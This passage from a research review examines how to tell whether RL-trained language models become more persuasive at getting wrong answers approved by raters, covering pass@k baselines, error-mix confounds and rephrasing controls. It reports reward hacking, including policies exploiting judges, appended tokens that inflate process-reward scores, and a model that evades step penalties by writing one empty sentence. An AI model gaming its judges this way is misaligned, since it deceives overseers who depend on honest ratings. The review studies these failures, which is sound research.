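When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating near step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of training, at about step 460. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies achieved higher ratings, and the 8-billion-parameter policy was still near its best at step 450. The reasoning judge had been more accurate on existing stories, so this accuracy didn't predict how reliable it would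 remain during training.

Raychev and colleagues report the peaks by training step, so it isn't clear whether the largest policy exploited the judge more efficiently or had changed more by step 130. KL distances could help settle this, but the saved values had been smoothed, some were negative, and the researchers decline to draw precise conclusions from them. The gold standard may also miss some flaws. In one setup with the verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories from the best-rated policy began with the same line.

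*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews the literature and also finds mixed evidence on size, noting that Gao and colleagues' result is based on two policies. None of these experiments measured how often human raters approve wrong answers at equal KL distance, so their results can't answer the question for a study of persuasion.

### Why gains follow the square root of KL

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer a mathematical explanation for the square root in these curves. Suppose the gold reward of possible outputs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that learns from M comparisons and moves at most K nats can then gain no more than:

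σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. With plenty of data, a policy of any size that moves 2 nats can gain at most two standard deviations. This supports using KL distance as a common scale, but the standard deviation σ can differ between policies. If a large policy's answers vary less in quality, it can gain less at the same distance, which may be one reason the larger policy in the 2022 experiment improved less.

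With little data, log(1 + 2pM) is the smaller term, and increasing the KL distance can't raise the limit. Two policies should therefore train against the same reward model, or at least against reward models trained on the same comparisons. Otherwise one may reach its peak earlier because its reward model had less data.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt from one policy. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the test barely distinguishes between the two curves. They used no human raters and trained no policies, and with only one policy they couldn't test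 the effect of policy size.

### Predicting the curves from human ratings

Researchers can use human ratings to predict how quality will respond to a small amount of optimization, before they train anything. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, propose a method called PACE. With K for the KL distance, it predicts:

gain ≈ A√K + BK

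This has the same form as the best-of-n curve, with A replacing α and B replacing −β. A is the product of √2, the correlation between the proxy score and human-rated quality, and the standard deviation of that quality. B corrects for curvature, and if it is negative, the gains begin to level off. Several people rate each item so that one person's rating can serve as the proxy and the others' ratings as the standard. A model can also supply the proxy.

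Choi and colleagues estimated A and B on 30% of the items in several collections of rated summaries, translations and stories. In the other 70%, they gave high-scoring items more weight and compared the change in human-rated quality with the prediction. On the summaries, quality rose by 0.215 on average at a KL distance of 0.10 nats, and the prediction was off by 0.017 on average.

In principle, a study of persuasion could estimate A from the starting model's answers, once for approval and once for correctness. Suppose the approval and correctness rates are both 50%, so each has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the reward model's scores correlate at 0.5 with approval but only 0.2 with correctness. Without B, the formula predicts that approval will rise by 11 percentage points and correctness by 4.5 at 0.10 nats. Repeating this for both policy sizes would give an early warning if the reward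 model favored convincing errors more strongly among the large policy's answers.

The warning would cover only very gentle optimization. Choi and colleagues checked the formula mainly at distances up to 0.10 nats, and even picking the better of two outputs usually moves the policy about 0.19 nats from the starting model. Real training may also achieve less than the formula assumes. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO to an average distance of 0.04 nats, the measured gain was 0.021, about half the 0.042 that ideal reweighting of the same answers achieved. A second reward model scored the answers in that test, so it is still unknown how well the method predicts human ratings of a trained policy.

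## Subtracting what the starting model could already do

A large policy can have a higher false-approval rate than a small one at equal KL distance simply because its starting model already did. To find out what RL added, raters judge four sets of answers to the same questions: those of the small and large models before RL, and those of both after it. For each size, researchers subtract the starting model's figures from the trained policy's, then compare the two changes. In this invented example, raters judge answers to 1,000 questions:

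| | Approval | Correctness | True-approval rate | False-approval rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before RL | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Small, after RL | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Change | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Large, before RL | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Large, after RL | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.935 | 0.66 |
| Change | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.14 |

RL raised correctness by 0.10 at both sizes. Approval rose less for the large model (0.08 against 0.10), but its false-approval rate rose more.

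Before RL, f was already 0.16 higher for the large model. RL then raised it by 0.10 for the small model and 0.14 for the large one, a difference of 0.04. After RL, the gap between the sizes is therefore 0.20, the original 0.16 plus the extra 0.04. A study that rated only the trained policies would find the 0.20 gap but couldn't determine how much of it existed before RL. The 0.04 is the least certain of these figures because it is calculated from all four rates and includes the sampling error of each.

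RL also changes which questions a policy gets wrong, and raters may find errors easier to spot on some questions than on others. Wen and colleagues therefore calculated the false-approval rate only on questions that their model got wrong both before and after RLHF. This controls for the question but not the error, since the model may make a different mistake on the same question after training. With four policies, the set of questions that they all get wrong also becomes small. Here it can't exceed 200, the number that the large trained policy gets wrong, and these questions are probably among the hardest. A study should report f both for all the questions each policy gets wrong and for the shared set.

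### Fine-tuned or pretrained

The model fine-tuned on demonstrations differs from the trained policy only by the RL stage, so it is the right baseline for isolating the effect of RL. Testing the pretrained model instead measures what it could do before it was trained to follow instructions.

Rater approval is a poor measure of a pretrained model's capability, because the model often writes rambling or unformatted text that raters will reject regardless of what it can do. Suppose they approve 25% of the small pretrained model's wrong answers. A study that used this model as its baseline would report that f rose by 0.21 and would wrongly attribute to RL the 0.11 of that rise that came from the demonstrations. It is better to test the pretrained model against an answer key, with several attempts per question.

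The 0.16 difference between the fine-tuned models can't come from this RL run, because neither model had been through it. But earlier training data may have reflected what raters like. A lab may keep only the demonstrations that reviewers approved, or fine-tune on answers from an older chatbot that went through RLHF. Text from such chatbots also ends up in pretraining data. If a large model imitates the persuasive habits in this material better than a small one, training on text that people approved of could have caused part of the 0.16 difference.

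A lab could check this by fine-tuning both sizes again on demonstrations that no rater selected. If the difference shrank from 0.16 to 0.06, the selection of demonstrations would probably explain most of it. (Whether the larger model argues better or makes subtler errors is a separate question.)

### Points or log-odds

RL raised approval from 80% to 88% for the large model and from 60% to 70% for the small one. The large model gained less in percentage points (8 versus 10) but more in log-odds (0.61 versus 0.44), where the log-odds of a rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)).

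Both descriptions are correct. Percentage points measure the additional approvals: 80 per thousand answers for the large model and 100 for the small one. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, where a rate has less room to change. RL removed two fifths of the large model's rejections (from 200 to 120) but only a quarter of the small model's (from 400 to 300).

The false-approval rate has the same problem. It rose more for the large model in percentage points (14 against 10) and in log-odds (0.58 against 0.42). But as a proportion of its starting value, it rose by 27% for the large model and 28% for the small one, so on that scale RL did not have a greater effect on the large model.

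The finding that RL raised f at each size holds on any scale, because changing the scale can't turn a rise into a fall. But which rise is bigger depends on the scale unless one range lies inside the other. If RL had taken the small model from 0.40 to 0.46 and the large one from 0.36 to 0.50, the large model's rise would be bigger on every scale. The actual ranges, 0.36 to 0.46 and 0.52 to 0.66, don't overlap, so some scales would reverse the result.

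Economists have a related problem with difference-in-differences studies, which compare the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. These studies assume that both groups would have changed equally without the treatment. Roth and Sant'Anna (2023), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that this assumption holds on every scale of measurement essentially only if treatment is as good as random for part of the population and, for the rest, the distribution of outcomes without treatment stays the same over time. A starting model meets the second condition if the raters don't change, since its answers wouldn't change without further training. The before-and-after comparison within each size is therefore valid on any scale, but the comparison of effects between sizes still depends on the scale chosen.

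Points suit a lab that wants to know how many more wrong answers its raters will approve. Log-odds suit a researcher who wants to know whether RL shifted raters' judgment equally strongly at both model sizes, because the same shift moves a rate of 50% by more points than a rate of 90%. Readers of a published analysis should check which scale it used, because a linear regression tests the extra effect in points, a logistic regression tests it in log-odds, and the two can disagree on the same data. Researchers should choose the main scale before they see the ratings and report results on both.

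### Repeated attempts as a baseline

A rise in correctness doesn't show whether RL taught the policy anything new. Suppose the starting model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and the trained policy solves it in 60%. The starting model could already produce the solution, and RL may only have made it more likely to appear on the first attempt.

The usual way to test what the starting model could already do is to give it many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.05 and 64 attempts, that chance is 96%.

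Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the number r that are right. They then calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. Putting r/n into the simpler formula gives a figure that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains. With one right answer in ten attempts and k = 5, the simpler formula gives 41% and the better one gives 50%.

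If RL only made known solutions more likely, the starting model should catch up as the number of attempts, k, grows, and it can even overtake. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with two sets of success rates on three problems. The first set is 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second is 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt per problem, the first set averages 53% and the second 13%. With 20 attempts, the second set leads by 84% to 67%, because a problem with a success rate of 0.001 will almost always remain unsolved.

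### Does RL teach anything new?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL against a verifier on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The mathematics experiments started from pretrained models, while the programming and visual reasoning experiments started from instruction-tuned models because RL directly on a pretrained model tends to be unstable and less effective for those tasks.

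One of their own training runs used Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, and competition mathematics:

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

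The model became much more reliable, while the range of problems it could solve shrank slightly. In another comparison, a starting model was tested on 30 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, and solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23.

A right answer found after many attempts might be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the starting model and the RL-trained model each had 25 that they solved only rarely. The starting model gave sound reasoning in at least one attempt on 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model did so on 23 of its 25. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL mainly helps a model find solutions it could already produce. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the model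 could solve.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that many of the starting models' right answers follow from bad reasoning. They counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another language model judged its reasoning sound. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its starting model up to 1,024 attempts on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The 2025 problems appeared after the starting model's training cutoff, so memorization is an unlikely explanation. But the trained model showed no gain on Minerva, and the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, makes mistakes. Yue and colleagues had people check the reasoning, but only on a few dozen problems, so neither check is conclusive.

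Another objection is that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem during training. If even one succeeds, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a right answer, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256 noticeably. It can still make the model's outputs less varied, so that the model no longer solves some other problems. In their experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

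Chen and colleagues also found that training made some problems solvable that the starting model had failed 256 times, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. This is good evidence that the overall decline depends on how developers choose training problems.

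But counts of newly solved problems need a control. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If it does, it still has a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 attempts without any further training. A study should draw a second batch from the starting model and count the problems solved only in that batch, which appear newly solvable by luck.

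In the clearest counterexample, *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote programming puzzles in a syntax they had invented, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. Before RL, a 4-billion-parameter model failed every puzzle in one family, with 128 attempts at each, and after RL it solved them all.

Pass/fail rewards alone had not worked on these puzzles. The RL algorithm scores each attempt against the average for its group, so when every attempt fails, all get the same score and the model learns nothing. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to pass/fail. Success stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before rising suddenly. In easier settings, they found that RL mostly sharpened existing skills.

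Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, overcame the same obstacle by adding a teacher's worked solutions for 20 hard problems in each of three rounds. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points with this method and fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RL. Even a few worked solutions can make a large difference, so the gain can't be credited to RL alone. What the model learned earlier also matters. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), the trained model kept its lead at large k only if its starting model had already learned the component skills. Otherwise, the starting model caught up by 32 attempts.

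The evidence on tool use is weaker. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two linked searches. It solved 77 before RL and 81 after, gaining five questions and losing one. If RL made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance about 22% of the time. On mathematics without tools, the model solved 84 of 100 problems both before and after RL.

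Model size may also affect the answer. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its starting model on AIME problems at every k tested. But Yue and colleagues saw a different model of that size fall behind its starting model on the AIME 2024 problems, so the training recipe probably matters too. A study that compares sizes should plot pass@k separately for each one.

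*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the dispute unresolved. It suggests that RL sharpens skills where the starting model already succeeds and may add new ones near the edge of what it can do. That fits most of these results, but *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a practical way to look for such losses by sorting problems according to how the starting model does on them, from easy to out of reach. It predicts that losses will concentrate on problems the starting model rarely solves.

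All of these experiments rewarded answers that a verifier accepted. RL on human approval could affect pass@k differently, since it also rewards wrong answers that raters like.

### Raters usually see one output

For someone who sees a single answer, a rise from 5% to 60% is a large improvement even if the starting model could have found the solution in 64 attempts. The whole rise therefore counts as a gain in correctness, without subtracting the starting model's pass@64. Pass@k is still useful for explaining the gain, because if the starting model reaches the same answers in k attempts, RL may have improved how the model selects among its possible answers rather than expanded what it can solve.

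A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognize the right attempt. Suppose a rater reads the small starting model's attempts at the 5% problem one at a time and stops at the first one they approve. With the approval rates from the table, the chance that this answer is right is only 11%:

(0.05 × 0.84) / (0.05 × 0.84 + 0.95 × 0.36) = 0.11

For the trained policy, which is right 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 74%, despite its higher false-approval rate.

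Repeated sampling can also provide a baseline for persuasion. RL may have taught the policy a new way to mislead, or made it more likely to give a kind of wrong answer that the starting model already gave occasionally. To test this, researchers can use the reward model for best-of-64 sampling from the starting model, and mix the selected answers in with the others that raters judge. If raters approve the wrong answers among them as often as they approve the trained policy's wrong answers, selection alone could account for the rise in f. If they approve them less often, RL may have taught the policy something new, or the reward model may be poor at picking answers that raters find convincing.

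## Telling more persuasive errors from errors that are harder to spot

A policy may have a false-approval rate f well above the starting model's after RL without having become more persuasive. It may just have stopped making obvious mistakes, leaving the ones that raters usually miss. This change in the error mix is the hardest confound in a study of persuasion, because it remains even with a sound answer key, fixed raters, equal KL distance and a starting-model baseline.

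Suppose raters approve 20% of answers with an obvious error and 60% of answers with a subtle one, whichever policy wrote them. A small and a large policy answer the same 400 questions (the numbers are invented):

| | Small policy | Large policy |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 120 | 20 |
| Of these, approved | 24 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
| Subtle errors | 80 | 80 |
| Of these, approved | 48 (60%) | 48 (60%) |
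| All wrong answers | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, approved (f) | 72 (36%) | 52 (52%) |

The large policy makes as many subtle errors as the small one and 100 fewer obvious ones. Raters approve each kind of error at the same rate for both policies, so they approve 20 fewer wrong answers from the large policy. But f rises from 0.36 to 0.52 because obvious errors fall from 60% of the wrong answers to 20%.

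### Reweighting to a common error mix

If researchers know what kind of error each wrong answer contains, they can ask what f would be if both policies made the same mix of errors:

1. Experts find the error in each wrong answer and assign it to a kind.
2. Researchers calculate f separately for each kind and each policy.
3. They pick one mix, such as the average of the two policies' mixes, and apply it to both sets of rates.

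When weighted by the average mix of 40% obvious and 60% subtle errors, both policies have an f of 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.44, and the rise disappears.

If the large policy did argue better, some of the rise would remain. Suppose raters approved 25% of its obvious errors and 70% of its subtle ones. Its f would be 0.61, which is 0.25 above the small policy's. At the common mix, the figures would be 0.52 and 0.44, so 0.08 of the rise would come from raters approving more errors of the same kind, and the other 0.17 from the change in the mix. (This is Kitagawa's formula again, with kinds of error as the categories.)

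The method requires counting approvals separately for each kind of error. The overall approval rates of 0.36 and 0.52 and the two mixes of errors give two equations, which can always be solved for the two unknown rates, here 20% and 60%. But those equations assume that each kind of error has the same approval rate under both policies, which is what the study is meant to test.

The labels also have to be based on the errors, not on the ratings. If "subtle" means that most raters missed the error, reweighting will remove nearly any rise in approval, including one caused by more persuasive arguments. To avoid this, one expert can write down the bare mistake, such as "treats two dependent events as independent", and another can judge how hard it would be to spot from that note, without seeing the policy's prose.

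Even a small share of labeling mistakes can make a shift toward harder-to-spot errors look like persuasion. If experts put 20% of the errors in the first table into the wrong category at random, the reweighted figures would be 0.39 and 0.50. About 0.11 of the original 0.16 rise would remain and look like persuasion, although there was none. With 5% of the labels wrong, about 0.04 would remain. Using only two broad categories causes a similar problem, because the large policy's "subtle" errors may be subtler than the small policy's. A rise that remains after reweighting is therefore weak evidence of persuasion unless the labels are accurate and fairly fine-grained.

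### Stronger models make errors that verifiers miss

The mix of errors seems to change a great deal in practice, so the confound probably matters. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, answer problems and judge the answers from all 15 models. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language. Each verifier saw a problem and one answer, without the answer key, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

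Each model attempted each problem 64 times. To measure error detection, the researchers kept only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer per problem from each model. On the same set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B approved 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers followed the same pattern in all three domains.

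The researchers think this is because stronger models make fewer surface errors (contradictions, basic slips in arithmetic or facts, and answers that never reach a conclusion). They had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for these errors, and the share containing one fell as the models got stronger. In the answers the researchers read themselves, a strong model would miss something early on, such as one of several cases to consider, and then reason consistently from there.

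This looks very much like a change in the mix of errors, but the study doesn't rule out persuasion. It held the problems fixed and let the errors vary, so better writing could explain some of the drop in detection. GPT-4.1-mini may also have missed contradictions in the strong models' answers for the same reasons the verifiers did. Whether an answer reaches a conclusion is arguably as much a matter of presentation as of error.

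The verifier's similarity to the generator could also matter, since Qwen2.5-72B was judging another Qwen model. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that model judges favor models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This similarity probably exaggerates the fall from 68% to 17%, but it can't easily explain why verifiers from other families show the same pattern.

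Harder problems mostly made the verifiers reject more right answers, and had no consistent effect on how many wrong ones they caught. If people behave similarly, choosing questions of equal difficulty won't equalize f.

The change in f can cancel much of a model's advantage. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered out the answers it judged wrong, the lead shrank to 2.5 points. GPT-4o caught fewer of the larger model's errors, so the larger model gained less from the filter.

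*Guiding Through Complexity* (2024) offers a check on error mixes that doesn't depend on an automatic labeler. The researchers read four models' wrong solutions to 60 hard mathematics tasks and counted the faulty steps. Solutions from the worst of the four, an early version of Command R, had faults in 62.6% of their steps on average, compared with 11.7% for GPT-4o-mini. A rater who checked one step at random would find a fault more than five times as often in Command R's solutions. A hurried rater would presumably approve many more of GPT-4o-mini's wrong solutions, regardless of how the two models wrote.

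### What human ratings add

The verifiers in these experiments were models, and the evidence from people is more limited. The best of it comes from the 2024 comparison of raw and shaped models by Zhou and colleagues (a different Zhou). They recruited participants online, mostly non-experts, and asked them to mark each output as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or to say they were unsure.

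Participants rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions, or to a wider range of anagrams, where people can check a proposed word letter by letter. On questions about cities and science, and on tasks such as reformatting data, the researchers found almost no level of difficulty at which participants reliably caught errors. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more answers to them.

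So how often people approve an error depends heavily on how easy it is to check, as the confound requires. The shift from unanswered questions to plausible wrong answers in the same study also changes the error mix. But the study covers models only up to early GPT-4, and its main results don't separate those models, so they can't show how much this shift raised f. A new study could measure this by having experts label the kinds of errors several policies make and then collecting ratings for each kind.

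### A perfect check that appeared to fail

A change in the mix of errors can also make a judge look worse when the judge itself has not changed. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) demonstrates this with tasks that have two requirements. In one, a model proposes engine designs, and a design succeeds only if it is feasible and meets a mass requirement. An automatic check judges only feasibility.

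They measure the check by its AUC, short for area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the check scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of 0.5. Let q be the share of failures that are feasible and fail only on mass. Then:

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

A_own is the AUC when the failures are all infeasible designs, which the check is supposed to catch. A_cross is the AUC when the failures are all feasible designs that miss the mass requirement. A check that is always right about feasibility has an A_own of 1. It gives every feasible design the same score, so successful designs tie with feasible failures and A_cross is 0.5. Its overall AUC is therefore 1 − q/2.

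After training on preferences, the share of designs that met both requirements rose from 2.6% to 9.5%. As the model learned to make feasible designs, q rose from about a third to 97%, and the AUC of the perfect check fell from 0.833 to 0.515. Someone watching the AUC would conclude that the check had become nearly useless, or that the model had learned to fool it. On school mathematics problems, where the check looked only at the format of the answer, the AUC of a perfect check fell from 0.922 to 0.519.

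The same applies to human approval. For a rater who gives only yes or no, the AUC is (1 + t − f)/2, where t is the approval rate for correct answers and f is the approval rate for incorrect ones. In the first table, t is 0.80 for both policies, and the raters' AUC falls from 0.72 on the small policy's answers to 0.64 on the large policy's. For both policies, the AUC is 0.80 against obvious errors and 0.60 against subtle ones, so the overall fall comes from the large policy's higher share of subtle errors. Lower rater discrimination on a stronger model's outputs is therefore not evidence that the model has learned to persuade raters.

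A fall in AUC isn't evidence against persuasion either. In another of their experiments, a learned feasibility check rated a generator's designs as almost certainly feasible (0.9999), but only 1.8% of them were. The generator really was exploiting the check, and such exploitation can produce the same fall in AUC. Telling more persuasive errors from errors that are harder to spot requires looking at the check's performance on each kind of failure.

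A lab that acts on the overall number can make its evaluation less accurate. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with software for analyzing heart recordings, whose designs had to meet memory and speed limits. They retrained an accurate check of those limits on the trained model's latest outputs, using overall success as the label. Its AUC on older outputs fell by 0.09 to 0.12 for one type of check and 0.43 to 0.48 for another. The checks were small automatic classifiers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people, but a lab that retrained its raters only on a strong policy's errors might see something similar.

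The trained models in that experiment also show a limit of reweighting. In the four Llama-based runs that the researchers could evaluate, no usable set of outputs contained any violations of the memory and speed limits. If a large policy makes no obvious errors, nobody can measure how often raters would approve them, and the comparison has to drop that category. Mixing stored errors from the starting model into the rating sessions would at least show whether raters can still catch them. When the researchers added correctly labeled old failures back to their retraining data, the check kept its accuracy.

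### Questions that both policies get wrong

The alternative to labeling errors is to choose or construct answers so that the errors match. The easiest way, which Wen and colleagues used, is to compare f only on questions that both policies get wrong, but the policies' mistakes on those questions can still differ. The fall from 68% to 17% in the verifier experiment occurred on problems that every model had got wrong.

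A stricter version keeps only the questions on which both policies give the same wrong final answer. This works best with multiple-choice or numerical answers. If models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, as Goel and colleagues report, two strong policies will share more wrong answers than a weak policy and a strong one.

Two policies can still reach the same wrong answer through different mistakes. One may get 12 by adding wrongly and the other by misreading the question. The questions on which both policies give the same wrong answer are also unusual, because that answer is often a common misconception. Raters may share the misconception and approve both answers regardless of how the policies argue. The study will then find little difference between the policies, even if the large one is more persuasive on other questions.

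### The same wrong answer, written up by each policy

Researchers can also have both policies argue for the same wrong answer. For example, a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends up 4% lower, but a tempting wrong answer is that it returns to where it started. Each rater sees one of the two arguments, mixed in with many ordinary answers. If raters approve the large policy's argument more often, that policy has argued more convincingly for the same conclusion.

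Researchers can supply the false step, in this example that equal percentages cancel out, so that the error is fixed as well as the conclusion. Otherwise the large policy may reach the same conclusion through a subtler mistake, and the study would again be comparing different errors.

This method measures only what a policy can do on request. A policy might argue persuasively for an assigned wrong answer but never do so unprompted. It might also refuse, hedge or hint that the answer is wrong because its developers trained it to be honest. Researchers need to decide in advance how to handle refusals, since dropping them leaves only the questions on which the policy complied. The method is more informative when researchers apply it before and after RL. If the large policy gets better at arguing for assigned wrong answers during training on approval, it has learned something about presentation,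 even if it uses that skill only sometimes.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which are automatic judges that score the steps of a solution and not just its final answer. They took eight flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems and searched for 100 tokens that would raise their scores when added. For one judge with 1.5 billion parameters, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens, mostly formatting and connecting words such as "therefore", raised the average score of eight other flawed solutions from 0.31 to 0.92.

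The flawed reasoning stayed the same, so the added text accounts for the entire rise. But the attack barely changed the scores from a 7-billion-parameter version of that judge, and a third judge's scores went down. The result is a reason to test human raters this way, but it doesn't show how they would respond, because people would probably find 100 stray tokens odd.

### Crossing errors with presentation

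A 2×2 design puts both explanations in one experiment. Experts reduce each wrong answer to an outline of its steps, including the error, and each policy then writes up its own outlines and the other policy's. Raters judge all four combinations, without seeing the same question twice. The false-approval rates might look like this (invented numbers):

| | Written up by the small policy | Written up by the large policy |
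|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the small policy | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Errors made by the large policy | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Across each row, the large policy's presentation adds 0.04 to f for the small policy's errors and 0.05 for the large policy's errors. Down each column, the large policy's errors add 0.11 in the small policy's words and 0.12 in the large policy's words. On average, presentation accounts for 0.045 of the 0.16 difference between the policies, and the errors account for 0.115. The two effects do not seem to depend strongly on each other, since the columns differ by similar amounts in both rows. If good writing helped only with subtle errors, for example, the columns would have differed much more in one row than in the other.

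Both policies should also rewrite their own answers. If only two of the four combinations used rewritten answers, any effect of rewriting would look like an effect of mixing. Comparing the rewritten answers with the originals shows whether rewriting alone changes f.

The main practical problem is that a strong policy may notice an error in the outline and fix it or warn about it. It will do this most often with obvious errors, so the remaining errors will be subtler than the original set. Experts who don't know which policy wrote each version should check that the error is still there. If it is missing from any version, the study should drop all four.

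Deciding what belongs in the outline is a deeper problem. Suppose a policy recommends a drug and leaves out the one trial that found serious side effects. If the outline records that omission, it counts as an error. Otherwise, each policy may or may not mention the trial, and leaving it out counts as part of the presentation. Selective omission is probably one of the more effective ways to mislead, so the researchers need a rule for it before they write the outlines.

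### Rephrasing every answer

A simpler method is to have a third model rewrite every answer from both policies in one plain style, keeping each claim and step. Suppose f was 0.36 and 0.52 before rewriting, and 0.37 and 0.48 after. The gap shrank from 0.16 to 0.11, so about 0.05 of it came from differences in wording and layout that the third model removed. Both policies write their own answers, so this method is closer to ordinary use than assigning them answers or outlines.

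The third model may change too much or too little. If it repairs some errors or smooths over contradictions, it changes the content along with the style, and it may do this more for one policy than the other. If it keeps the original's length, order and level of detail, much of the presentation remains, so the gap shrinks too little. Rewriting correct answers as well helps to detect damage, because t will fall if the rewritten versions are harder to follow.

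The best-known number from this method is that 43% of the reward a policy gained in training vanished when its responses were rephrased. Gupta and Joshi cite it in their survey of verifiers as evidence that process reward models reward surface form over logic. It comes from Tiwari and colleagues, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL against the judge that the 100 tokens had fooled. They trained it on 2024 competition problems and tested it on those from 2025:

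| Answers scored by the judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model before RL | 0.246 |
| Model after RL | 0.641 |
| Model after RL, rephrased | 0.472 |

RL raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing took away 0.169, or 43% of the gain.

The researchers don't report a score for rephrased answers from the model before RL, so the experiment lacks an important control. If rephrasing had also lowered the pre-RL model's score by 0.05, learned style would account for 0.119 of the gain, or 30%. If it had raised that score by 0.05, learned style would account for 0.219, or 55%. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores two larger judges gave by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. This makes a large correction less likely, but neither judge was used in this training run.

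The other 57% wasn't a gain in correctness, since the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems never rose above about 4% during training. It may have come from errors that this judge was worse at detecting, or from elaborate-looking reasoning that rephrasing doesn't simplify. The figure also applies to only one of the two judges the researchers trained against. Against the other, which penalized wrong steps, the model learned to write only a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no steps to penalize.

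No human took part, so the 43% is weak evidence of how much of a rise in human approval would vanish. It does illustrate why a study should rephrase the trained policy's own answers, since judges that hardly respond to rephrasing on ordinary text may respond much more to text from a policy that has trained against them.

### Planting errors

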